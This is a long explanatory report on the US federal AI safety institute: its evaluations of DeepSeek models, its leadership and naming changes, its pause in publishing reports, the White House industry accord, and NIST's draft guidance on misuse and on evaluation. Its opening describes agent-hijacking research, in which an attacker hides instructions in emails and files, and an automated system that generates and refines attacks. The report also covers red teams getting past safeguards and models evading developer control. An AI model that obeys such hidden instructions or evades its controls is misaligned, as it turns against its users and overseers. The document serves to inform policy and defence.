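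Research on agent hijacking is an example. An AI agent that reads a user's emails and files may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them instead of the user's. The unit published its first experiments on this in January 2025, when it was still AISI. Its staff had built a copy of an office software suite and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. By March 2026 CAISI also had an automated system that generates attacks, keeps the ones that work best and varies them. The system measures how much effort an attacker needs to break a given model, and CAISI argues that ordinary security benchmarks overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt. NIST reported that the system found strong attacks against leading models and that Chinese models were much more vulnerable.

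The international work also continued under a different name. AISI had helped launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. NIST's later notices name the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science as the publisher of shared testing practices.

### The DeepSeek evaluations

The clearest product of the new tasks Lutnick assigned is a series of reports on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on whether Chinese frontier models repeat the Communist Party's talking points and reflect its censorship, and for the results to be published "as appropriate".

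For the first report, later in 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others built privately by CAISI with universities and federal agencies. NIST announced that the DeepSeek models' security shortcomings and censored answers might put application developers, consumers and national security at risk. It also acknowledged that DeepSeek was a leading developer and had contributed to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models.

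Keeping benchmarks private stops developers from training models on the questions, but it also means outsiders cannot fully repeat the comparison. That matters more than usual here because the same center is charged with promoting American dominance of AI standards, which gives it a stake in the result. Its security findings may well be right, and independent researchers can check them by running their own attacks on DeepSeek's openly available models. A reader who wants a neutral ranking of American and Chinese models has good reason to look for that kind of confirmation first.

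CAISI evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. This was the most recent model evaluation in a NIST news list from June 2026, and it appears to be the last one CAISI published before officials reportedly told the institute to stop.

By then CAISI ran four kinds of tests: automated tests of general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics; national security tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities; quick evaluations of new Chinese models; and security tests of agents. For the national security tests, it chaired a task force called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), with members from DHS, the Energy Department, the Pentagon, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. TRAINS passed its findings to national security officials to use in their work, while CAISI published its reports on the Chinese models.

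### New partners and a new consortium

CAISI added partners in 2026. Its agreement with GSA covers evaluating AI that the government is considering buying for USAi, a federal AI service. It signed a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and had research or data agreements with Scale AI, the RAND research institute, several universities, and the evaluators METR and SecureBio. These agreements give it private benchmarks and company data on how AI is spreading.

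NIST also runs a consortium of outside organizations, which began as the AI Safety Institute Consortium and is now the NIST AI Consortium. More than 290 organizations belonged to it in March 2026, when NIST was planning a "re-envisioned" version. By June, NIST had announced that the new version would concentrate on innovation and adoption, with six task groups on different aspects of measuring and evaluating AI. Despite the name change, much of the groups' work is still what a safety evaluator needs.

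On 5 May 2026 Commerce announced its broadest testing arrangement so far. Microsoft, Google and xAI had agreed to give its testers their new frontier models before release, to check for cyberattack vulnerabilities, the risk of military misuse and national security flaws. The department later took the announcement down. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*, which relied on Reuters, reports that the link led to an error message by the afternoon of a later Monday. The deletion did not itself cancel the arrangement, and the tests may have gone ahead, but outsiders lost access to the official text of what the companies had promised.

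### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns, an AI researcher, became head of CAISI in April 2026 and was dismissed after four days. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, raised the dismissal in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, writing that many people believed the cause was the administration's hostility toward Burns's former employer. Khanna is an opponent of the administration and was reporting a rumor, so his letter does not establish why Burns was dismissed.

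Chris Fall took over the same month. He had been a senior adviser in the Commerce Department and had earlier run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned in July, after three months. A department official said everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was interim (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, NIST's director, also became acting head, and Commerce officials expected to name a permanent successor within weeks.

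They had not done so by 8 November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of that date, says the unit has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the unit more money and support. Lutnick's six tasks for it include testing American and foreign frontier models, following international competition and representing the country abroad. CAISI can't do all of that in much depth with $10 million a year and an acting director who also has to run NIST.

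### The halt in evaluation reports

In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, citing anonymous sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that the pause was to last while the government carried out Trump's latest executive order on AI, and that it came during a dispute inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models before release and how much the public should see.

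Trump had signed that order, on AI security, on 2 June. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, noted in a letter of 26 June that the order directs the Treasury secretary and the heads of the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. He asked for CAISI to resume publishing. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) stresses the center's work on weaknesses in Chinese models and presents publication as helping American competitiveness.

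Khanna's August letter made a similar complaint about the end of reports on Chinese propaganda and censorship. A Republican and a Democrat both wanted more of the work that Trump's own Action Plan had requested, so the pause is hard to explain as a rejection of AISI's old agenda. A wish to control information about model capabilities while testing policy was being rewritten is a better explanation. The handling of the new policy also fits this explanation. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to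 a letter from the White House's cyber office reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The reported instruction concerned reports on particular models, which is narrower than the Associated Press's statement in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". Guidelines on how to test any model are separate work, and NIST kept publishing them after the 2025 renaming. In the first three months of 2026, it released a draft on automated evaluations, as well as publications on statistics and on monitoring after release, and was planning guidelines on agent security.

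A guideline recommends an evaluation method, while a report on a particular model shows how testers applied one, including the scores, the problems and the judgments they had to make. Other evaluators can also check their own results against the report's. Without such reports, a company following NIST's advice has no official example of a careful evaluation.

Some of NIST's other AI work does not depend on the center. The AI Risk Management Framework belongs to the agency's Information Technology Laboratory, so neither the change of directors nor the pause in reports affected it directly.

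### "Super Intelligence" and the White House

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that made "Super Intelligence", or SI, the government's official name for AI. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), notes that the order left the legal definition of AI unchanged. By the next day, 30 September, NIST had retitled its general page on AI *Super intelligence* (2017), though the page's menu still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework". The center's new name was in use by 12 October.

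Unlike Lutnick's change of name in 2025, this second one seems to have come without a new list of tasks. It is a nuisance for anyone who cites the center's work, because the same unit has published documents under three names and the current one wrongly suggests that it deals only with machines that exceed human ability.

The change in who directs the center matters more. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with Commerce and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration makes its AI decisions. Six months earlier, according to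 a Commerce official, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the center.

Burns left and Fall arrived in April, six months earlier. If the account is right, two White House officials already shared control of the center when it stopped publishing in June. Budd addressed his letter to those two men, not to Lutnick. This fits the account but does not prove it, since both men also had wider responsibilities for AI policy.

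In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, CAISSI remained in the Commerce Department, and Raman, as NIST's director, was its acting head.

Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings on topics like cybersecurity and biological weapons, which would benefit the companies being tested. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the hope was to have nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Others think staff close to the president will have more prominence, and perhaps more money, than a small office inside NIST.

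The second view is plausible. The center has been short of money and permanent leaders under Commerce, and Reuters describes it as having a role in the administration's framework for testing models before release. A warning about a dangerous model could reach a decision-maker faster from inside the White House. But the loss of public reports has already happened, and the gain in influence is still only a prediction. The center also had little legal independence to lose. The Associated Press calls it an independent division of Commerce, but one commerce secretary created it, another rewrote its tasks, and the president could have dismissed either of them. The main protection for its findings was its habit of publishing them, along with NIST's reputation as a technical agency.

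### The White House Accord

Trump announced a voluntary agreement with AI companies on the same day as the naming order. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the agreement as working with companies instead of regulating them. The six signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) writes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that their commitments concern internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards.

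Trump then formed a task force to coordinate policy. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* dates the announcement to 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The accord itself had no deadlines until the task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed on these:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hires an external auditor, and announces a plan and timetable for technical controls.
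- By 31 January 2027, each has minimum internal standards for those controls.
- By the same date, each aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This is close to the danger that Lutnick left out in 2025, a model acting outside its developers' control. The administration is now addressing it again, but through the companies and the auditors they hire.

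CAISSI has no task under any of these milestones. Kratsios attended the meeting, which links the center to the task force, and its testers could in principle supply the methods that the auditors will need. As of early December 2026, the companies were to write their own minimum standards, so the problem of comparison that DHS described in 2024 would remain.

The pledges remain voluntary. No date is set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A month before the deadlines were agreed, the Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would check whether the companies kept their pledges.

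## NIST AI 800-1, the draft guidance on misuse of AI models

The White House Accord leaves companies to write their own minimum standards for monitoring their models. Long before the accord, the AI Safety Institute had drafted a common method for addressing a related danger, people deliberately misusing a model. That draft, NIST AI 800-1, offers voluntary guidelines for developers of dual-use foundation models, as Biden's order defined them.

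The U.S. AI Safety Institute issued two public drafts of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. The first, from July 2024, has 19 pages before its notes. The second, from January 2025, has 58. Most of the extra length is in new appendices on measurement, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks.

Both drafts cover the use of models to develop weapons, to carry out cyberattacks, and to make sexual images of children or of real adults without their consent. Accidents are out of scope, as are the many small, specialized models that people can also misuse. The draft gives developers no method for handling a model that evades human control on its own, although the definition it takes from Biden's order includes that ability. In its *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that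 works on the risk of losing control of AI, accepted the narrow focus but asked for later guidance on accidents and misalignment.

### What a developer does and records

The institute set seven objectives, and the second draft lists 20 practices under them. Each practice comes with recommendations and a list of documents that would show whether the developer had carried it out. A developer may use a different practice if it documents the alternative to a similar standard and explains why it works at least as well. The lists of documents are therefore the most concrete part of the guidance, and a developer who produced all the documents would have records that an outsider could check.

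**Objective 1, identify potential misuse risk,** starts before training. The developer forecasts the new model's abilities from one or more "proxy models", which are models already in use that should have similar abilities. People have had the chance to misuse a proxy model, so there may be evidence of how much it helped them and how well its safeguards worked. The developer records which proxies it chose and how it expects the new model to differ from them.

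The developer then writes threat profiles, each with four parts: the malicious task, the people who might attempt it, the way they could use the model for it, and how this could cause harm. One ability may need several profiles. For example, a criminal gang and a hostile state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently. The developer keeps the list of profiles, an explanation of how it chose them and why they are sufficient, and a plan for adding more.

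For each profile, the developer estimates how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. It then compares this risk with what the same people could do using other models and tools, and the difference is the marginal risk. A model that only repeats what a search engine already finds adds little risk by this measure, even if the information is dangerous. The developer also considers barriers outside the model, such as controls on physical materials. It files one assessment per profile and, where it can, a comparison of its past predictions with what happened after similar models came out. Few companies publish such a comparison, which would be a good test of whether to trust their forecasts.

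**Objective 2, plan to manage misuse risk,** has the developer match each expected capability to the safeguards it would need and write down why they should be enough. A second document sets out the resources, the timetable, and what the developer will do if later tests show that the safeguards do not work.

**Objective 3, protect the model from unauthorized access,** deals mainly with theft. Someone who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's monitoring and train away its refusals. The developer should consider who might try to steal the model, including its own staff, and may hire testers to attempt a break-in. It should keep summaries of this evidence and of its security measures. Under one of the draft's strictest recommendations, a developer should build a model whose safety depends on secrecy only when the risk of theft is low enough, and should adjust or halt the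 work if that risk rises.

**Objective 4, measure misuse risk,** has two practices. In the first, the developer tests what the model can do during training, after training and once it is part of a product. The developer starts with quick automated tests. If the model fails at a task clearly easier than the misuse in question, that is some evidence that it lacks the capability for the misuse. Passing shows little about whether it has that capability, so the developer moves on to slower, more realistic tests. Testers should also try to get the best performance they can from the model, with better prompts, extra tools or further training, because an attacker would do the same. The developer keeps a list of tests and results for each threat profile, a description of each method detailed enough for someone to repeat it, and an analysis of what the results imply about risk.

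Under the second practice, a red team tries to get past the safeguards. The team should know at least as much about the model as an attacker would. If it has less time or skill than the attacker, the developer should compensate by making the team's task easier. The developer records the team's goal, expertise, resources and level of access, and how far it got.

**Objective 5, mitigate misuse risk before deployments,** covers the decision to release a model. The developer installs its safeguards, collects evidence that they work, and estimates the remaining risk. If the risk is still too high, the developer considers more safeguards, more time for testing or a more limited release. The institute also suggests a "margin of safety", a buffer for workarounds that users will discover after release, which should be bigger where the possible harm is more severe or less certain. In the final document,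 the developer explains why it decided that it had managed the risk adequately and that the remaining risk was within its own tolerance.

**Objective 6, monitor and respond to misuse,** applies after release and mostly calls for policies. The developer describes how it monitors each channel through which people get the model, who handles incidents, and how employees and outsiders can report problems. It publishes rules for disclosing flaws, promises not to sue or ban researchers who follow them in good faith, and offers rewards for flaws they find.

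Objective 7 of NIST AI 800-1 is to disclose misuse risk management practices. NIST AI 800-1 recommends that the developer publish a transparency report and update it with each major version. The developer should also share more detailed records with other developers and with companies that build on the model, and report verified incidents to incident databases. It may share sensitive details only with national security authorities.

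The draft sets out what a developer should find out and write down about misuse risk, but leaves the developer to decide how much risk is too much. It also has a section on how immature the methods for testing models and safeguards are. Testers cannot easily imitate a determined attacker, results on one task may not carry over to another, and there are few ways to judge whether a safeguard will hold in real conditions.

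### What commenters wanted and what they got

The first comment period ran from 26 July to 9 September 2024. The guidance was voluntary, but commenters argued over its wording, partly because they expected it might become compulsory. *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), from the software industry association SIIA, pointed out that Colorado had already written NIST guidance into its AI law, and asked the institute to consider what would happen if a regulator required each practice.

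The second draft differs from the first in these ways, among others:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal risk | A comparison with other tools, without the term | Defines what the guidance applies to |
| Unacceptable risk | A threshold for each threat profile | No thresholds; safeguards matched to capabilities |
| Release when the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel | Modify or delay |
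| Red teams | Independent outside experts | Independence is one factor in choosing a team |
| Who receives detailed records | Independent people able to make failings public | Other developers, deployers and others, "as appropriate" |
| What to report | Incidents and hazards | Incidents of misuse |
| Companies other than the developer | Outside the focus | Suggested steps for each group |
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | No separate guidance | Appendices D and E |

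#### Marginal risk and open models

Much of the criticism concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and nonprofits that promotes open AI, objected that the first draft expected developers to monitor use and withdraw access, which they cannot do once the weights are public. It asked the institute to give such tasks to whichever company was best placed to do them. A researcher at the Mercatus Center (2024), an economic policy institute at George Mason University, complained that the draft treated open-source AI as an afterthought. The think tank TechFreedom went further in *NIST Draft Guidance Inherently Hostile to Open Source AI Models*.

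These critics had a precedent in a report just published by another Commerce agency, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which judged open models by their marginal risk. NTIA argued that government should not restrict an open model more tightly than other systems with a similar balance of benefits and risks. SIIA, the AI Alliance and TechFreedom asked the institute to use the same test. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, also asked for consistency with the NTIA report.

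The institute largely did what they asked. The first draft already told developers to compare a model with the other resources an attacker had, but in the second draft the institute limited the whole document to marginal risk. It also added suggestions that suit open models, such as offering a model through a controlled online service before publishing its weights, and working with hosting sites to deal with versions modified for misuse. The AI Alliance later said that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

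Marginal risk is a fair test for a single model, but it has a weakness when many companies use it. If one company releases a model that gives attackers real help, the next can count that model among the tools attackers already have and find that its own equally helpful model adds almost nothing. If each new model is slightly more helpful than the last, every release can pass while the total risk keeps growing. A fixed point of comparison, such as the tools available in a particular year, would prevent this. The institute did not set one, but it told developers to update their estimates as the world changes. In the appendix on chemical and biological misuse, it also told them to consider baseline risk alongside marginal risk.

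#### The rest of the supply chain

SIIA and the AI Alliance both wanted guidance for companies other than the original developer. The Alliance gave the example of a model that summarizes text. Summarizing a restaurant's lunch options and summarizing potential threats from a terrorist organization are the same technical task with very different risks, and only the company that builds the application knows which one the model is being used for.

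In response, the institute wrote a new section for eight groups: computing providers, sites that host models, companies that adapt or deploy them, app stores and other platforms, outside evaluators, academic researchers, government agencies, and the public. For example, it suggests that computing providers help protect model weights and that app stores adopt terms of service that discourage misuse. Outside evaluators can use the documentation lists to decide what to review. These suggestions are short, and none has its own documentation list, so it would be harder to check whether a cloud company had followed them than whether a developer had followed the guidance for developers.

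#### Thresholds

In the first draft, the institute told developers to decide what level of misuse risk they would not accept and to set a threshold for each threat profile. The most detailed criticism came from Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in Oxford. Their paper, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, distinguishes risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold is a probability and severity of harm that the company will not exceed. A capability threshold is something the model can do that triggers a requirement for particular safeguards.

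Schuett and colleagues argue that nobody can yet estimate the probability of, say, an AI-assisted attack well enough to base a release decision on it. They recommend that companies base these decisions in practice on capability thresholds, because capabilities can be measured more reliably. Risk thresholds would mainly help set the capability thresholds, since a company needs some idea of tolerable harm to work out which capabilities are dangerous. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already making decisions in roughly this way.

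The institute took only part of this advice. It dropped the practice of setting risk thresholds and told developers to match capabilities to safeguards, but did not tell them to decide in advance which test result would make a safeguard necessary. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) asked the institute to have companies decide what risk is unacceptable before they measure it. This seems to me the most important request the institute left open, because a company that sets its limit after seeing the results can always set it where the model passes.

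#### Requests the institute left out

The GovAI researchers also wanted a clearer scope. They counted at least 180 released models that met the measurable parts of the order's definition, or about 120 excluding narrow models such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought few if any posed serious risks at the time, but a cautious company could not be sure its model was exempt. They suggested identifying models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations as likely to be covered and expecting more of their developers. The second draft has no such figure and says only that practices may vary with the developer's size and resources.

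For the largest models, the researchers also wanted a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear and aviation companies already write them. The draft calls for most of the components, but a developer can produce them as separate documents without showing that together they establish that the system is safe enough. The researchers also asked for advice on monitoring AI agents, whose harmful effects may not be visible in their written output. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) raised a similar concern about networks of agents, through which misuse could spread. The institute discussed agents in the cyber appendix but not in its monitoring objective.

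GovAI's researchers wanted companies to report near misses, and the Center for AI Policy later wanted them to report security incidents too. The second draft's reporting guidance is narrower than the first's. The second draft is also weaker on accountability, because the people who receive a company's detailed records no longer need to be independent of the company or free to expose its failings.

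The institute answered SIIA's request for technical guidance with a footnote and new appendices. The footnote acknowledges that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully with current science. The appendices are the second draft's biggest improvement. The institute gave developers much better advice on measuring risk, but asked less of them after they had measured it.

### The new appendices

Appendix C sorts tests by how closely they resemble the misuse. The closest tests nearly match it, such as an authorized attempt to break into a real computer system. These are followed by safe substitutes that need the same skills, single steps of the larger task, and tasks that need only similar skills. The least similar tests are tasks much easier than the misuse, which are useful mainly for ruling a danger out.

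Appendix D applies the guidance to chemical and biological misuse. The guidance has no equivalent appendix for radiological and nuclear weapons, although its definition of a dual-use foundation model covers both. The appendix describes three kinds of barrier that stop most people from causing such harm. Technical barriers are gaps in knowledge and skill. Operational barriers are shortages of money, time, equipment and materials. Motivational barriers include fear of being caught and the belief that the project is too difficult. A model can help more with some barriers than with others, and removing one may make little difference if the others remain.

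The draft then lists four ways to test a model. Automated benchmarks consist of hundreds or thousands of questions for the model to answer. Assistant tasks test whether the model's advice on a specific job would work. In expert assessments, specialists question the model and judge its answers. In uplift studies, people attempt a task with or without the model, and researchers compare the two groups. The institute considers uplift studies generally more reliable than expert opinion, because they measure what people can accomplish. They are also the most expensive, especially in a laboratory.

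For companies that cannot afford them, the appendix suggests comparing a model with one that others have studied thoroughly. In its example, laboratory studies have found that model A gives real help with a dangerous kind of task. Model B scores much lower than model A on related questions, so the developer concludes that model B's risk is manageable. The example is faulty because a model can be much less helpful than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. The reasoning would work if the studies had found that model A gave little help, which is perhaps what the drafters meant.

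Appendix E, on cyberattacks, contains the document's only worked calculation. It starts from the damage that a type of attack already does, then estimates how a model would change the number of attacks each attacker can attempt, the share that succeed, and the number of people able to attack. If a model automates work that now takes 20% of an attacker's time, each attack takes 0.8 of the time it did, and the attacker can carry out 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times as many. If each attack does the same damage as before, total harm rises to 1.25 times the baseline, so the marginal risk is 0.25 times the baseline.

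The institute warns that the actual increase could differ from this estimate. It could be smaller if the extra targets are harder to break into, or larger if cheaper attacks attract new criminals. For rare disasters, the institute suggests instead multiplying the impact by the increase in likelihood that the model causes. Both calculations depend on expert estimates, so their main benefit is that readers can see and challenge each assumption.

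### A worked example

Suppose a developer is preparing a general-purpose model that is better at science than anything already available, and wants to offer it online and publish its weights at the same time. The company and figures are invented, but the steps follow the second draft.

**The profile.** The developer picks its own previous model as a proxy and forecasts that the new one will be noticeably better at helping people solve problems in a laboratory. Appendix D offers three sample types of non-state attacker: an organized violent group, a trained scientist acting alone, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. The developer writes a profile for the last of these:

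- *Task:* obtain a known harmful biological agent.
- *Actor:* one to three people with no scientific training and little money.
- *Use of the model:* as a patient tutor that explains methods and helps to correct mistakes.
- *Mechanism of harm:* release of the agent in a crowded place.

The developer ranks the profile on three factors. Severity is high. The counterfactual effect, meaning the difference the model makes, could be large because these people have little chance of success without help, though it might be smaller for a trained scientist. The likelihood that the model overcomes the barriers is mixed because it may reduce the technical ones but cannot supply equipment or materials. The developer has no information about real groups of this kind, so it asks the government. Appendix D relies heavily on government contacts, and a small company or foreign evaluator without them would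 have to guess.

The model does well on automated questions, so the developer pays for an uplift study using harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills. It recruits 120 beginners. Half may use the internet and existing AI tools, and the other half may also use the new model. Of the 60 people in each group, nine succeed in the first and 15 in the second.

The success rate was 15% without the model and 25% with it, a rise of 10 percentage points. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −4 to +24 points. The model may make no difference, or it may more than double a beginner's chance of success. The institute recommends samples big enough to rule out a worrying effect, and this sample is too small to do that. The developer would need about 480 people in each group to narrow the uncertainty to 5 points either way, which would be a very large laboratory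 study.

A red team then tries to get forbidden help from the model despite its safeguards, and succeeds a few times. The developer fixes those weaknesses and has the team try again. These fixes and tests don't protect the downloadable version, because users can remove its safeguards.

When evidence is unclear, Appendix D advises caution, especially about wrongly concluding that a model is harmless. The developer decides to offer the model online only and keep the weights private until it has better evidence. As the appendix suggests, it sorts capabilities by how useful they are for legitimate work. Anyone who verifies their identity can use the model to review scientific literature, but detailed laboratory help is limited to people whose institution the developer has confirmed. The model refuses requests that have almost no legitimate purpose, such as help evading biosecurity checks. The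 developer records these reasons and its view that the remaining risk is within its tolerance.

Under the draft guidance, the public report describes the general types of attacker, the test methods, the number of participants and the uncertainty in the result. The full threat profile and the risk estimates for particular scenarios go only to a small group, which may include government agencies.

A second company could run the same study, get the same numbers and publish its weights. It would record that the measured effect was not statistically significant, that the remaining barriers were high, and that the risk was within its own, more generous tolerance. Critics could cite the draft's advice on caution, but the company would not have broken any limit. The draft therefore cannot ensure that companies with the same results make the same decision, but an evaluator with both files could see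 exactly where they disagreed, which most public safety reports do not allow.

### What became of the draft

The consultation on the second draft continued after Trump revoked Biden's order. NIST updated its announcement on 4 February 2025 and kept the 15 March deadline. The Center for AI Policy posted its comments on 19 March. It still addressed them to the institute, which it expected to produce a final version.

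By then, Executive Order 14110 had been revoked. The draft's introduction cites the order as one of its foundations, along with the National AI Initiative Act and Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024. The Federal Register notice that opened the second consultation, which appears in Justia's *National Institute of Standards and Technology 2025* (2025), presents the draft as a response to section 4.1 of the order. NIST could still have removed the references to the order and finished the document under the Act. It would not have needed a new definition of a dual-use foundation model, because the glossary repeats the order's definition in full.

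NIST does not appear to have finalized or withdrawn AI 800-1. Its list of current drafts, updated on 2 March 2026, still included the document under its original number and title almost a year after comments closed.

The listing is poor evidence that anyone was still working on the draft. The same list includes the July 2024 version, which the institute had already replaced, and drafts on other subjects, at least one from 2019. NIST seems to leave old drafts there whether or not it plans to finish them. NIST has since released separate drafts on benchmarks and uplift studies, which cover parts of Objective 4 but not the decisions about security, release and disclosure.

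The draft's status became less certain in June 2026, when Trump replaced Biden's national security memorandum and cancelled the "associated guidance." The cancellation could be read as covering AI 800-1, because the second draft cites a passage of Biden's memorandum that told the institute to write guidance for developers on managing these risks. The counterargument is that NIST never adopted the draft as guidance, and that it began as a response to a different order. The March list doesn't settle the question because it predates Trump's memorandum by three months. Anyone who needs the draft's status in December 2026 can check its current entry at NIST and record the date.

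Although the draft's status is undeclared, a researcher can safely cite it as a record of what the institute proposed in January 2025. The text has a number, a date and a permanent identifier, and it will probably not change, since nobody seems to be revising it. The citation should include "second public draft" and the name AI Safety Institute, because the document does not carry the unit's later names.

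An evaluator can use the documentation lists as a checklist, and a company can agree in a contract to follow them. Both should keep a copy and cite the exact version, "NIST AI 800-1 2pd" (January 2025), because it dropped the July 2024 draft's requirement that developers set risk thresholds.

Relying on AI 800-1 is riskiest for lawmakers. A statute that told companies to follow it would turn an unfinished text into law, including errors that NIST had not yet corrected. For example, the second draft cites the National AI Initiative Act under the wrong title of the US Code, and both of its subject appendices note that some section numbers may not match the main text. Companies could also argue in court about whether the government still endorsed the draft. A legislature that likes the method would do better to copy the parts it wants into its own bill.

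## The guidance on evaluating models that NIST issued in 2026

NIST left its draft on misuse, AI 800-1, unfinished. In 2026 it published several narrower documents on how to test AI systems and interpret the results. All are voluntary, and most are still drafts.

| Document | Subject | Issued | Last announced status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests | 30 January 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed 31 March |
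| AI 800-3 | Statistics for benchmark results | February 2026 | Published |
| AI 800-4 | Monitoring after release | Early 2026 | Published |
| AI 200-2 | Designing custom evaluations | 7 August 2026 | Initial public draft; comments closed 6 October |
| SP 2400-102 | Attacks on AI systems | 9 November 2026 | Initial public draft; comments open to 18 December |
| SP 2400-801 | Uplift | 24 November 2026 | Initial public draft; comments open to 22 February 2027 |

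After reportedly pausing its reports on individual models, the center also continued to write guidance, including NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026).

The move from managing risk to measuring it came largely from the center's instructions. In his order, Biden had asked NIST for guidelines on assessing and managing the safety of dual-use models. In June 2025 Lutnick asked the center for guidelines to measure and improve the security of AI systems. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* keeps that wording. In his Action Plan, Trump also told NIST to lead the development of a science of measuring and evaluating AI models.

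There was also a scientific case for the change. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, which Keller, Steed and Bergman posted on the center's blog before the center's second change of name, says that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, much less whether the measurement was valid. AI 800-1 told developers to choose safeguards and decide on releases based partly on such tests, so flaws in the tests would make those decisions worse.

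### AI 800-2: automated benchmark tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. In an automated benchmark, software gives the tasks to the AI system and usually scores the answers too. AI 800-2 covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* names its main readers as technical staff at companies that develop or deploy AI, and at outside evaluators. The draft has a glossary and three sections, which follow the steps of an evaluation in order.

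Evaluators first define what they want to learn, then choose benchmarks to suit. This is difficult because a benchmark may not measure the ability it is meant to measure, which specialists call the problem of construct validity. Keller and colleagues give the example of judging a system's mathematical reasoning by its accuracy on math problems, which may be a different ability. Similarly, in misuse testing, a high score on biology questions does not show whether the system could guide a beginner through a laboratory procedure.

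The second section of AI 800-2 covers setting up and running the test. Keller and colleagues list several open questions, including how much a score depends on the wording of the prompt and how to tell whether a system saw the test questions during training. Publishing a benchmark lets others repeat the test, but it also means the questions could be included in later training data.

The last section covers analysis and reporting. NIST hopes that better reports will help AI buyers as well as engineers, and mentions procurement decisions as one use for the reports.

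CAISI acknowledged that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective, and suggested that they may be most useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money. It also asked commenters which of its practices were already established and which were still emerging. SIIA had wanted a similar distinction in AI 800-1.

The center did not plan to publish the comments it received, so unless commenters publish their own, it will be harder for outsiders to trace who influenced the final text of AI 800-2 than it was for AI 800-1. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, whose ten members include the European Union, Japan and Kenya, has published its own list of practices and open questions on the same subject, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*. An evaluator outside the United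 States can therefore compare AI 800-2 with a text that several governments agreed on.

### AI 800-3: what a benchmark score estimates

AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, addresses a confusion in how people interpret benchmark scores. Jamison (2026), in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*, explains that NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions.

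Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, and evaluators ask a system each one ten times because the system's answers vary. (The figures here and below are invented.) The system always answers 60 questions correctly, answers 20 correctly half the time, and never answers the other 20 correctly. Its average score is (60 + 10) / 100 = 70%.

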